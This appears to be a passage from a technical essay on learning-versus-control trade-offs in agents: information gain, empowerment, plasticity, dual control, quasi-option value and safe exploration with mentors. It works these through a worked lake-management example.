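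Rewarding an agent for predicting its next observation causes other problems. The agent may settle in front of a blank wall, as Lidayan and colleagues also note, or it may change the world to make it easier to predict. Csaky (2026) proved in *Prediction and Empowerment* that an agent can overwrite its target and then predict it perfectly while learning nothing about the system's original state. For example, a manager that drains the lake can predict the water level without error, even if it never learned the original level.

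A better substitute is learning progress, which compares how well the model predicts an observation before and after learning from it:

learning progress = log P(o | model after learning from o) − log P(o | model before)

The information gain from the broken gauge is zero once the agent knows that its numbers are random. Elmoznino and colleagues studied whether a sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, could quickly supply a reward for information gain. They proved that no formula built from a limited number of the model's predictions matches information gain in every environment. But some of these rewards approach the true learning progress as observations accumulate, in problems where the result of each query depends on the query and on a fixed unknown but not on the agent's earlier actions. Repeated gentle samples meet this condition, but the hard test doesn't, because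 what the manager can observe later depends on whether the lake survived.

Rewarding learning progress steers an agent away from noise, but not from irrelevant facts. An agent rewarded for information gain would still count the pebbles, because the count can be learned. Only the value of information excludes the pebble count, and computing that value requires a list of the decisions the agent has yet to make.

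### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of influence that doesn't mention goals. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into a later observation:

E(s) = max I(a₁ … aₙ; o | s)

Here s is the current state, a₁ … aₙ is a sequence of n actions, o is what the agent observes afterwards, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions on action sequences. This quantity is the capacity of a communication channel in which the agent is the sender, the world is the channel, and the agent's sensors are the receiver.

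Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains empowerment as a combination of variety and control, using the identity

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

The first term is large when many different outcomes occur, and the second is large when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. An empowered agent therefore has many outcomes to choose from and reliably gets the one it chooses.

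Suppose the lake has a gate with two settings, one for high water and one for low. If the gate always moves to the setting the manager orders, the manager has 1 bit of empowerment. If it moves to the other setting one time in four, the manager has 0.189 bits. The gentle sample carries the same amount of information in the other direction, from the lake to the manager, because its reading is also wrong a quarter of the time.

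An agent's empowerment depends on what it can actually control, but the agent has to calculate it from its own model of how actions lead to observations, and that model may be wrong. If someone has cut the cable to the gate without the manager's knowledge, the manager calculates 1 bit of empowerment but has none. It may then protect a useless control panel, or take risks because it believes it could correct any damage later. An agent can also underestimate its empowerment if its model leaves out some of its influence. Because the original definition uses the agent's observations, it also omits effects that the agent can't detect. A manager that pollutes groundwater it never measures gets no empowerment from doing so.

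*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most influence available from a state, from effective empowerment, the influence that a particular way of behaving exerts. Access is closer to potential empowerment. For example, a hiker seeking potential empowerment would climb to the summit, where many trails begin, and stay there, while one seeking effective empowerment would take different trails on different days.

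An agent can have either information or influence without the other. Csaky proved that an agent can identify an unknown state of any size with no empowerment, like someone who can only watch through a window. An agent can also have any amount of empowerment while its observations reveal nothing about the hidden state. For example, a robot might control a light switch but be unable to tell whether a door is latched.

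### Counting outcomes and counting goals

A simpler measure of influence is the number of outcomes an agent could reach. In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of this number, so four distinguishable outcomes give 2 bits and eight give 3. The two measures differ when actions are unreliable, because the count includes outcomes that happen by luck.

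Other measures, such as Turner and colleagues' POWER, start from goals. The agent, or someone assessing it, lists many possible goals and averages how well the agent could achieve each one. The table compares the approaches for four versions of the manager's controls. The last column assumes the manager is equally likely to want high or low water.

| Controls | Possible outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Average chance of the wanted water level |
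|---|---|---|---|
| A gate that always obeys | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A gate that obeys 3 times in 4 | 2 | 0.189 | 0.75 |
| A gate that moves at random | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A lamp with eight colours, and water stuck at high | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |

The lamp scores highest on outcomes and empowerment, but it is no more useful than a gate that moves at random. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved that this kind of mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a robot assists a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. Under the first policy, the robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven unrelated switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight options per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment over three steps.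 Under the second policy, the switches do nothing and the person can achieve any of the goals. This gives 13 distinguishable histories (four goals, each reached at one of three steps, or no goal at all), or about 3.7 bits. A robot told to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, even though it blocks every goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random worlds, each with 50 states, five goals and eight actions. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's ability to achieve the goals. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was more likely in these worlds because every outcome was a possible goal and there was nothing like the irrelevant switches. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable first guess at useful influence only in a world with few irrelevant controls.

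Supporters of empowerment reply that an agent often doesn't know what it will want later, so a measure without goals is an advantage. Ji and colleagues give this reply some support. They considered an agent that learns a set of skills before it finds out its reward, with each state's reward drawn independently and no state favoured. In worlds with a finite number of states, the reward the agent can expect from its best skill is at least about half the information that its skills carry into the future (in natural units, where a bit is about 0.69). In one simulation, a key opened extra areas of a grid. The agent that sought potential empowerment picked up the key and then moved to the middle of the room, where it could reach the most places.

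However, the guarantee is only a minimum, and it doesn't rank states correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a state with two reliable destinations has more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones, but the second state prepares the agent better for an unknown reward. In worlds with continuous states, an agent's empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit shrinks towards zero, because the skills lead to places that are distinguishable but almost equally good. The guarantee also fails if future rewards are likely to depend more on some features of the world than on others, as is normal for a lake manager.

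### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

Empowerment measures the information that flows from an agent to its environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a matching quantity, plasticity, for the information that flows from the environment to the agent. The paper models the agent and its environment as two systems that exchange symbols. The agent chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, and the environment produces each observation in the same way.

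Ordinary mutual information can't separate the two directions, because it is symmetric. If the actions and observations match, either side might be copying the other. Abel and colleagues therefore built on directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. At each step, one takes the information that the actions so far carry about the newest observation, leaving out whatever the earlier observations already revealed. The sum over all steps is

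I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Swapping actions and observations in the definition, while accounting for which comes first, gives I(O → A). Abel and colleagues extended the definition to any stretch of time, so one can measure, for example, how much the first week's observations affected the third week's actions.

Empowerment is the largest I(A → O) over the agents under consideration, and plasticity is the largest I(O → A) over the environments under consideration. For a single agent in a single environment, there is nothing to maximise, so the two quantities measure the information that actually flows in each direction. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed script has zero plasticity.

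The definitions treat the agent and the environment alike, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, each of whom is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, and the more Bob's play can depend on them. An agent therefore can't secure influence through good design alone, because it has no empowerment if the environment doesn't respond to its actions.

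Their second main result limits the sum of the two quantities. Massey had shown that the two directed flows add up to the ordinary mutual information between actions and observations. That total can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, so

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(n_O × log₂ |O|, n_A × log₂ |A|)

where n_O and n_A are the numbers of observations and actions in the period, and |O| and |A| are the numbers of different observations and actions possible at each step. (The published formula counts one step too few in each period; this version counts them all.)

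Suppose the agent and the environment each send one of two symbols at every step, for ten steps. Plasticity and empowerment can then total at most 10 bits. If the environment sends random symbols and the agent repeats each one, plasticity is 10 bits and empowerment is zero. If the agent sends random symbols and the environment repeats them, the values are reversed. Csaky derives a similar limit for the case where everything between the two sides passes through a link that can carry b bits. Outgoing influence and incoming evidence must share those b bits.

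Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, numbered from 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in its current room. In room i, pulling the lever changes the light with probability i/n; otherwise, a random process determines the light. In room 0 the lever does nothing, so the mouse can only react to the light. In room n the lever always works, so a mouse that keeps pulling it controls what it sees and gets no new information from the light. In the rooms between, the mouse has some influence over the light and gets some information from it.

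In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) built an agent that plans to maximise plasticity. In their smallest test world, which had two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound on learning about the world and influencing it applies only when both are measured over the same steps. An agent can therefore do both by spending some steps mainly observing and others mainly acting, and Abel and colleagues expect that agents may alternate in this way. For example, a lake manager can sample the water in spring and treat it in summer.

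The limit is also higher than most real systems need. With 1,000 possible readings and 1,000 possible settings at each step, ten steps allow almost 100 bits, while the manager needs only 1 bit to learn the state of the lake and 1 bit to choose a treatment. The hard test is dangerous because it can kill the lake, and removing the limit by giving the manager unlimited sensors and controls would not make the test any safer.

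Plasticity also differs from information gained about the system. The agent that repeats ten random symbols has as much plasticity as the bound allows and learns nothing. Room 0 has the same problem if the light follows a fair coin and the mouse knows this, because the room is then a noisy TV. Abel and colleagues also consider a light whose odds drift over time, which does give the mouse something to learn. In another of Lucas and Precup's tests, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where its movements had random results or to one where the results were fully predictable. The agent that maximised plasticity headed for the random room.

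The difference can be calculated exactly for the lake. Suppose the manager takes one gentle sample and applies whichever treatment the reading recommends. In a robust lake, the reading still varies, with a 75–25 split, and the treatment varies with it. The plasticity is therefore 0.811 bits, all of it from noise in the sample. If the manager instead uses a harmless test that always reveals the true state, the result in a robust lake is always "robust", so nothing varies and the plasticity is zero. The same holds for a fragile lake.

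| Query | Information gain (bits) | Plasticity in either lake (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle sample | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Harmless perfect test | 1 | 0 |

Abel and colleagues note that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, and they suggest that variants based on the agent's memory or beliefs would behave differently. If the chance process that made the lake robust or fragile were also counted as part of the environment, both queries would have a plasticity of 1 bit, which still wouldn't distinguish the good test from the poor one. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) recommends reporting plasticity together with a separate sign of learning, such as how much the agent's internal parameters changed, because high plasticity may reflect only quick reactions.

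### Counting the same thing twice

Adding measures of learning and influence to an agent's reward is a mistake if the agent already plans well, as the split by Lidayan and colleagues shows. An ideal planner's estimate of its future reward already includes the value of what it has learned and of the position it is in, since both affect what it will achieve, so a bonus for either counts that value twice.

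Suppose the manager adds 1 point of utility for each bit of information gain. Three gentle samples then score 2.84 + 0.45 = 3.29, and the hard test scores 2.4 + 1 = 3.4. The bonus leads the manager to choose the hard test, even though it is worse than not testing.

A bonus for influence can make an agent too cautious. Suppose the treatment has a weight of 10 and the manager has time for only one query. The gentle sample is worth 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 and the hard test 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so the manager should choose the hard test despite the risk. If it adds 1 point for the 1 bit of influence a living lake offers, the totals become 7.5 + 2 + 1 = 10.5 and 0.8 × 13 = 10.4, and it chooses the gentle sample instead. The bonus double-counts the risk, because the original figures already included the loss of everything the manager could do with the lake.

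Bonuses can still help agents that fall short of the ideal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an agent with limited computing power may serve its designer better if its internal rewards differ from the designer's goals. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* describes experiments in which well-chosen rewards helped agents that could plan only a few steps ahead, assumed they could see everything, or made other false assumptions.

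The clearest case is a short planning horizon. If the manager plans for one season but the lake will be needed for ten, a bonus for ending the season with a living lake can account for the value of the other nine. The bonus should roughly equal the value the manager would achieve in those nine seasons, and the designer should remove it if the manager later learns to plan for all ten.

A poor model can also be a reason to add a bonus for new observations. Many learning algorithms act on their current estimates and ignore the value of learning more, which the bonus partly corrects. In active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, agents choose actions by a score that adds expected utility and information gain. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that this score approximates the ideal planner's policy through the value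 of information. The information gain term then accounts for the value of learning that the agent's planning leaves out.

Unknown future goals are the hardest case to judge. If the manager can list the goals it might be given and assign them probabilities, it can average over them in its ordinary calculation and needs no bonus. Empowerment is useful when nobody can write such a list, but without the list there is no way to check whether the controls empowerment favours will matter.

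Designers can also arrange a bonus so that it guides learning without changing which behaviour is best. Lidayan and colleagues give each history a potential φ, such as the number of different places visited so far, and pay the agent for changes in it:

bonus at step t = γ × φ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the agent adds up its bonuses over a long future, each φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. Only the starting potential remains, and it is the same for every policy. They prove that a bonus of this form leaves the best way of learning unchanged.

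Some proposals drop the agent's objectives altogether and score an action by the bits of information it provides plus the bits of influence it leaves. Suppose the manager will choose between two treatments in every later season, so a living lake offers 1 bit of influence per season and a dead one offers none. Over K later seasons, one gentle sample scores 0.189 + K, and the hard test scores 1 + 0.8K.

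| Later seasons counted | One gentle sample | Three gentle samples | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 2.45 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 3.45 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4.19 | 4.45 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 5.45 | 5 |

The hard test scores higher than the single gentle sample until the manager counts at least five later seasons, and higher than three gentle samples until it counts at least three. These thresholds come from treating one bit of information as equal to one bit of influence, which has no general justification, and they don't measure anything about fish or drinking water. Suppose someone adds two more treatments that only tint the water. A living lake now provides 2 bits of influence per season, and the single gentle sample overtakes the hard test at three seasons instead of five, although nothing the manager cares about has changed. A manager that values later seasons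 by what it will achieve in them doesn't need this exchange rate, but it has to plan that far ahead.

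## Deciding when to learn now and when to protect later access

A manager that plans several seasons ahead also has to plan for its own learning. Its actions in spring affect what it will know in summer, and whether they were worthwhile depends on what it can do with that knowledge. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this problem in 1960 and named it dual control. In the 1970s, economists took up the related problem of how soon to make an irreversible decision.

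### Beliefs as part of the state

Feldbaum treated what the controller doesn't know as part of the system's state. As Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the state then includes physical quantities, such as the water level, and unknown parameters, such as how far the water moves when the gate moves. The controller can't observe the parameters, so it plans with its beliefs about them. The lake starts in the state "alive, and 50% likely to be robust", and a gentle sample moves it to either "alive, and 75% likely to be robust" or "alive, and 25% likely to be robust".

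If b stands for the physical state and the beliefs together, the best value the controller can achieve satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over actions [ expected utility now + Σ P(o | b, action) × V(b after the action and o) ]

The controller solves this by working backwards from its last decision, a method called dynamic programming. The lake manager's last decision is treatment. If the manager has confidence q in one of the two states, treating a living lake is worth 2 + q. One gentle sample always leads to q = 0.75, so taking one sample is worth 2.75. The second term of the equation includes both the benefit of learning and the loss from a dead lake.

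Environmental scientists call this problem adaptive management, according to *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020). The equation is easy to write down but usually impossible to solve exactly, because the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. If the manager uses 100 levels to describe its belief about each unknown, a table of its possible beliefs needs 100 entries for one unknown and 10 billion for five. Adding objectives enlarges the table only if they depend on new unknowns.

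Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) extend the exact solution in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* by studying a controller that learns how strongly a system responds to several inputs. Its belief consists of a best estimate and a measure of the remaining uncertainty. They noticed that the squared size of the estimate plus the total variance stays the same on average, whatever the controller does, because an informative action turns variance into movement of the estimate. They used this to prove that the Bellman equation has a single solution of the right kind even when inputs and costs have no upper limit. The proof replaces the usual bell-shaped noise with noise that takes discrete values, and how much this changes the best policy is an open question.

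Practical controllers use approximations. Some add a small disturbance to their actions so that they always learn something, and others set a minimum size for their actions or a maximum for their uncertainty. Klenske and Hennig revived a more careful method that Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom developed in 1973. The controller first plans as if its best estimates were correct. It then estimates how uncertainty and future observations would change the plan's cost. Finally, it compares different values for its next action and picks the one with the lowest approximate cost.

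### Caution and probing

Uncertainty gives a controller a reason to act less and a reason to act more. Suppose the water is 10 cm too high and the manager doesn't know the gain of the gate, meaning how many centimetres the water moves per unit of gate movement. Its best estimate is 1, with a standard deviation of 3. Random inflow with a variance of 1 also affects the level, and the manager wants the smallest expected squared error. Klenske and Hennig give formulas for two simple controllers (here moving the gate is free):

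certainty-equivalent: u = −μx / μ²

cautious: u = −μx / (μ² + σ²)

Here x is the error in the level, μ the estimated gain and σ its standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent controller assumes the true gain is μ. The cautious controller minimises the expected error at the next step.

| Controller | Gate movement | Expected squared error at the next step | Standard deviation of the gain afterwards |
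|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gate alone | 0 | 101 | 3 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −10 | 901 | 0.1 |
| Cautious | −1 | 91 | 0.95 |

The certainty-equivalent controller does far worse than leaving the gate alone, but it accidentally learns the gain almost exactly. The cautious controller gets the best result at the next step and learns much less. As its uncertainty grows, it acts less, so it learns less and stays uncertain. In extreme cases it stops acting, which control engineers call the turn-off phenomenon.

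Suppose the installer may have wired the gate backwards, so the gain is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the inflow changes the level by up to 1 cm in either direction. The average gain is zero, so both controllers leave the gate alone forever. If the manager has two steps left, doing nothing gives a total expected squared error of 201. If the manager instead moves the gate by one unit, the change in water level shows how it is wired, and the manager can correct the level at the second step. This reduces the total to about 102. Moving the gate by ten units reveals no more and raises the total to about 201. With only one step left, even the small movement is a mistake, because the manager can't use what it learns. Klenske and Hennig make the same point about their own example, where probing appears only when the controller plans at least two steps ahead.

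In some systems, probing is useless at any horizon. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse about linear systems with squared costs. They concluded that it is optimal for a controller to treat its estimates as the truth if and only if its actions can't affect the accuracy of its later estimates. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a flaw in one half of the proof and gave a counterexample, a system in which actions affect accuracy but treating the estimates as the truth is still optimal. The other half stands, so the manager has no reason to probe if it will get the same readings whatever it does.

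The answer also depends on the criterion. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, solved a problem in which the controller wants the lowest possible guarantee on the largest error that ever occurs:

next error = a × error + control + disturbance

The disturbance can be anything from −1 to 1, and the constant a is unknown but lies between −Δ and Δ. The best possible guarantee on the error is 1 + Δ, and the controller that achieves it never probes. It tracks which values of a fit the data so far and acts as if the middle one were true. Suppose Δ is 3 and the error starts at zero. A disturbance can push the error to 1, which reveals nothing about a, and the next error can then reach 3 + 1 = 4. If the controller had added a probe of 0.5 at the start, the error could have reached 1.5 and then 5.5 before the controller could use what it learned from the probe.

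A lake manager that judges each option by its worst possible outcome would refuse the hard test if it carried any risk of collapse. It would also see no benefit in a gentle sample, because the reading might be wrong.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an economic analysis of whether to begin irreversible development of a natural area now or wait until more is known. Claude Henry published a related analysis of the same question that year. The OECD defines the resulting concept, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

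Suppose a town can build on a wetland beside the lake. Building on all of it brings a gain of 1 now and either a gain of 4 or a loss of 3 later, with equal probability. Building on part of it brings a proportional share of each figure, and leaving it alone brings 0. Nobody can restore the land once the town has built on it.

| Choice now | Nothing more becomes known | The answer arrives with time | Only building reveals the answer |
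|---|---|---|---|
| Build on everything | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Build on a tenth | 0.6 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the first column, the town builds on the rest later because the average later result is a gain of 0.5, and building on everything now is the best choice. If the answer arrives with time, waiting is the best choice because the town can then build only in the good case, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

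Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct a misreading of this result by pointing out that waiting isn't always right, even though quasi-option value is never negative. If building brought 2 now instead of 1, building on everything would be worth 2.5, more than the 2 from waiting. Fisher and Hanemann also point out that quasi-option value corrects an analysis that leaves out what the decision-maker will learn, and isn't a separate benefit to add to a correct analysis. A planner that solves the Bellman equation has already counted it, so adding it again would be the same mistake as giving a good planner a bonus for influence.

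The wetland's owner also shouldn't pay 1.5 for the chance to wait. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) defines waiting value as the value of the best choice with information minus the value of the best choice without it. For the wetland this is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, because a town without information would have built at once. The paper shows that quasi-option value is an upper limit on this waiting value.

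### When only acting reveals the answer

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman, and separately Jon Miller and Frank Lad, considered the case where the consequences of development can be learned only by developing. The town then learns nothing by waiting. In the last column of the table, waiting falls from the best choice to the worst, and building on a tenth is worth 1.95.

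But learning by acting can lead to more preservation, because a partial test can replace full development. Without any information, the town would have built on the whole wetland. With a test available, it builds on a tenth and goes further only if the result is good. Attanasi and Montesano found the same pattern in a more general model, in which developing more gives a better chance of learning the answer. They were surprised to find that testing also becomes more valuable when the information is more likely to arrive by itself.

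Fisher and Hanemann accept that learning by acting strengthens the case for some development, but ask how often development is necessary for learning. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but someone who wants to know whether a forest's plants have medical uses can send biologists and leave the trees standing. They think the second kind of case is more common in environmental decisions, where the main unknown is usually the harm from development or the benefit of preservation.

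The minimum amount of action needed to learn anything is just as important. In Freeman's model, any development reveals everything, so the best test is the smallest possible one. The hard test on the lake is at the other extreme, because it is impossible to shock only part of the lake.

### How much risk the lake manager should accept

A threshold determines the manager's choice between the gentle samples and the hard test. Let c be the probability that the hard test destroys the lake.

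If only the treatment counts, the hard test scores 1 − c, because the manager treats the lake correctly whenever it survives. One gentle sample scores 0.75, so the hard test is better when the risk c is below 25%. Three gentle samples score 0.84375, which lowers the threshold to 15.6%.

The four other objectives make a living lake worth another 2. The hard test then scores 3 × (1 − c), one gentle sample scores 2.75, and three gentle samples score 2.84375. The hard test is better than one gentle sample if the risk c is below 8.3%, and better than three if c is below 5.2%.

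| Alternative to the hard test | Highest acceptable risk, treatment only | Highest acceptable risk, all five objectives |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 16.7% |
| One gentle sample | 25% | 8.3% |
| Three gentle samples | 15.6% | 5.2% |

All six figures come from one formula:

c < (1 − q) / (1 + W)

Here q is the probability of choosing the right treatment without the hard test, and W is the combined weight of the other objectives that need the lake alive. The numerator is what the manager loses by not knowing the right treatment, and the denominator is what it loses if the lake dies. At the actual risk of 20%, a manager that counts only the treatment prefers the hard test to one gentle sample but not to three. If it counts all five objectives, 20% is above every threshold, so it rejects the hard test.

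The extra objectives make the manager cautious because they depend on the lake but not on knowing which treatment is right. If the wrong treatment also ruined the fish, the drinking water, the flood storage and the recreation, one gentle sample would score 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, and the threshold would go back up to 25%. If two of those four depended on the treatment, the threshold would be 16.7%. The number of objectives therefore matters less than the number that depend on what the manager doesn't know.

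The manager can do better still by taking three gentle samples first and then deciding whether to run the hard test. Suppose the hard test carries a 5% risk of collapse. Running it at once is worth 2.85, and treating after three gentle samples is worth 2.84. If all three samples agree, the manager is 96% confident, and the 5% risk is above the formula's threshold of 1.2%, so it should treat the lake without the hard test. Otherwise it is 75% confident, and the risk is below the threshold of 8.3%, so it should run the hard test. This policy is worth 2.90 and puts the lake at risk only 56% of the time.

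A longer future can make the manager more cautious. Suppose it treats the lake every season for ten seasons, loses only that season's treatment score when it chooses the wrong treatment, and can take one gentle sample each season and remember them all. It would then expect about 1.26 wrong treatments in total, most of them early. An immediate hard test would prevent them but put ten seasons of utility at risk, totaling 30, so the threshold falls to 1.26 / 30 = 4.2%. If the manager could take only one gentle sample ever, it would expect 2.5 wrong treatments and the threshold would stay at 8.3%, so the longer future lowers the threshold only because the manager can use its access to keep learning safely.

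### Experiments on curiosity and control

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, studied agents that had to balance learning and control without outside reward. They built a small grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent started in one corner and had to pass a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. A shortcut to a larger area crossed ice, where the agent couldn't control its final position.

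The first agent knew its position and direction exactly and learned only what its actions did. Mantiuk and colleagues rewarded different versions of it for visiting unfamiliar places, for information gain, for empowerment, or for information gain and empowerment added together. Each version ran for 10,000 steps in five rounds. The version that sought information discovered the most but often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The version that sought empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died. The version that sought both explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it recognised them. It made more discoveries per death than the version that sought information alone.

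The second agent had to learn its own model of the world from images over a million steps. The version that sought empowerment now explored the whole starting room but still didn't get through the bottleneck. Combining the rewards helped here too, but less. In another test, agents trained on their internal rewards alone and then pursued ordinary goals in new layouts. Training on novelty or information gain prepared them better for predictable worlds, while training on empowerment prepared them better for random ones. The combinations were generally at least as good as any single reward.

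These results support the idea that curiosity and control correct each other's mistakes, at least in small grids. They are weaker evidence about irreversible loss, because the agent went on learning in a new episode after lava ended the last one, so a death lost it some time but not its whole future. The ratio of discoveries to deaths is also a poor guide to what an agent should do, because 100 discoveries with ten deaths score the same as ten discoveries with one death, even though the difference is decisive when there is only one lake.

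People also look for a mixture of variety and control. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of toy stars. One always produced the same size, whichever slot the star went into. Another produced three sizes at random. The third also produced three sizes, but each matched the size of the slot, so it offered both variety and control.

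When the participants had to make an extra small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the correct slot on the third machine. Guessing among the machines would have given 33%. Asked which machine they would keep for work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the third. For play, 31% of the children and 59% of the adults chose it, and both groups chose the random machine more often than they had for work. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine let the user control either the size or the brightness of the stars while the other varied at random. Most participants in both groups preferred the machine that controlled the feature they needed.

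The shift between work and play fits the idea that people accept less control when they have no particular result to achieve. But anyone who wants a star of a certain size has good reason to pick the machine that makes it reliably, whether or not they value control for its own sake. The machines also couldn't break, so participants never had to give up later use of a machine to learn more about it.

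### Exploring until something breaks

Researchers have often required a learning agent to eventually become optimal in any environment it might face. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this requirement is dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. They proved that, under one assumption about the true environment, any event, including the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen to such an agent or become inaccessible to it.

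The assumption, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment leads to almost maximal rewards forever. The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it stopped giving the lake a certain shock after 100 attempts. Some computable environment is identical to the real one up to that point but gives perfect rewards forever after the 101st shock. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, so it can't stop.
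2. If some sequence of actions has at least a fixed probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With a 1% risk, the agent survives 500 attempts less than 1% of the time.

The agent avoids destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities with at least some fixed chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. The proof does not establish this interpretation. A chess program has never been able to destroy itself, and they agree that nobody would call it incapacitated for that reason. An agent that made itself invulnerable would also satisfy the theorem.

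No Heaven is a mild assumption, and the agents of this kind that existed when Cohen and colleagues wrote explore in the same way without it. Requiring optimality in every computable environment is much less reasonable. An agent that maximises expected utility under its own beliefs doesn't meet that requirement and can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 forever after, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the average value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so it should stay with the safe action. The lake manager also maximises expected utility under its own beliefs, so it can avoid the hard test forever.

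The standard has another weakness, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low ones, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. An agent that picks the wrong action still counts as asymptotically optimal, because it does as well as possible from then on. No method of learning can solve this problem without outside help or prior knowledge.

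An agent can leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from them. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents and its mentor, while deferring on about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief while pursuing reward.

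Plaut and colleagues proved a stronger result for an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer in similar situations. Its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks both go to zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. But learning may be very slow when situations differ in many ways. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 but 0.53 for n = 10.

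The mentor's behaviour must also be learnable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), that without this condition any algorithm either constantly asks for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

An agent with no mentor can sometimes do nothing instead. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can either follow an existing policy, which can lose any amount, or abstain and get zero. Abstaining is safe but teaches the agent nothing. They proved that an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough. They also proved that no agent can learn well if every input is far from anything familiar, because there is no safe place to start. Their algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and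 abstains where the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. This works to the extent that similar inputs have similar results.

### Keeping a way back

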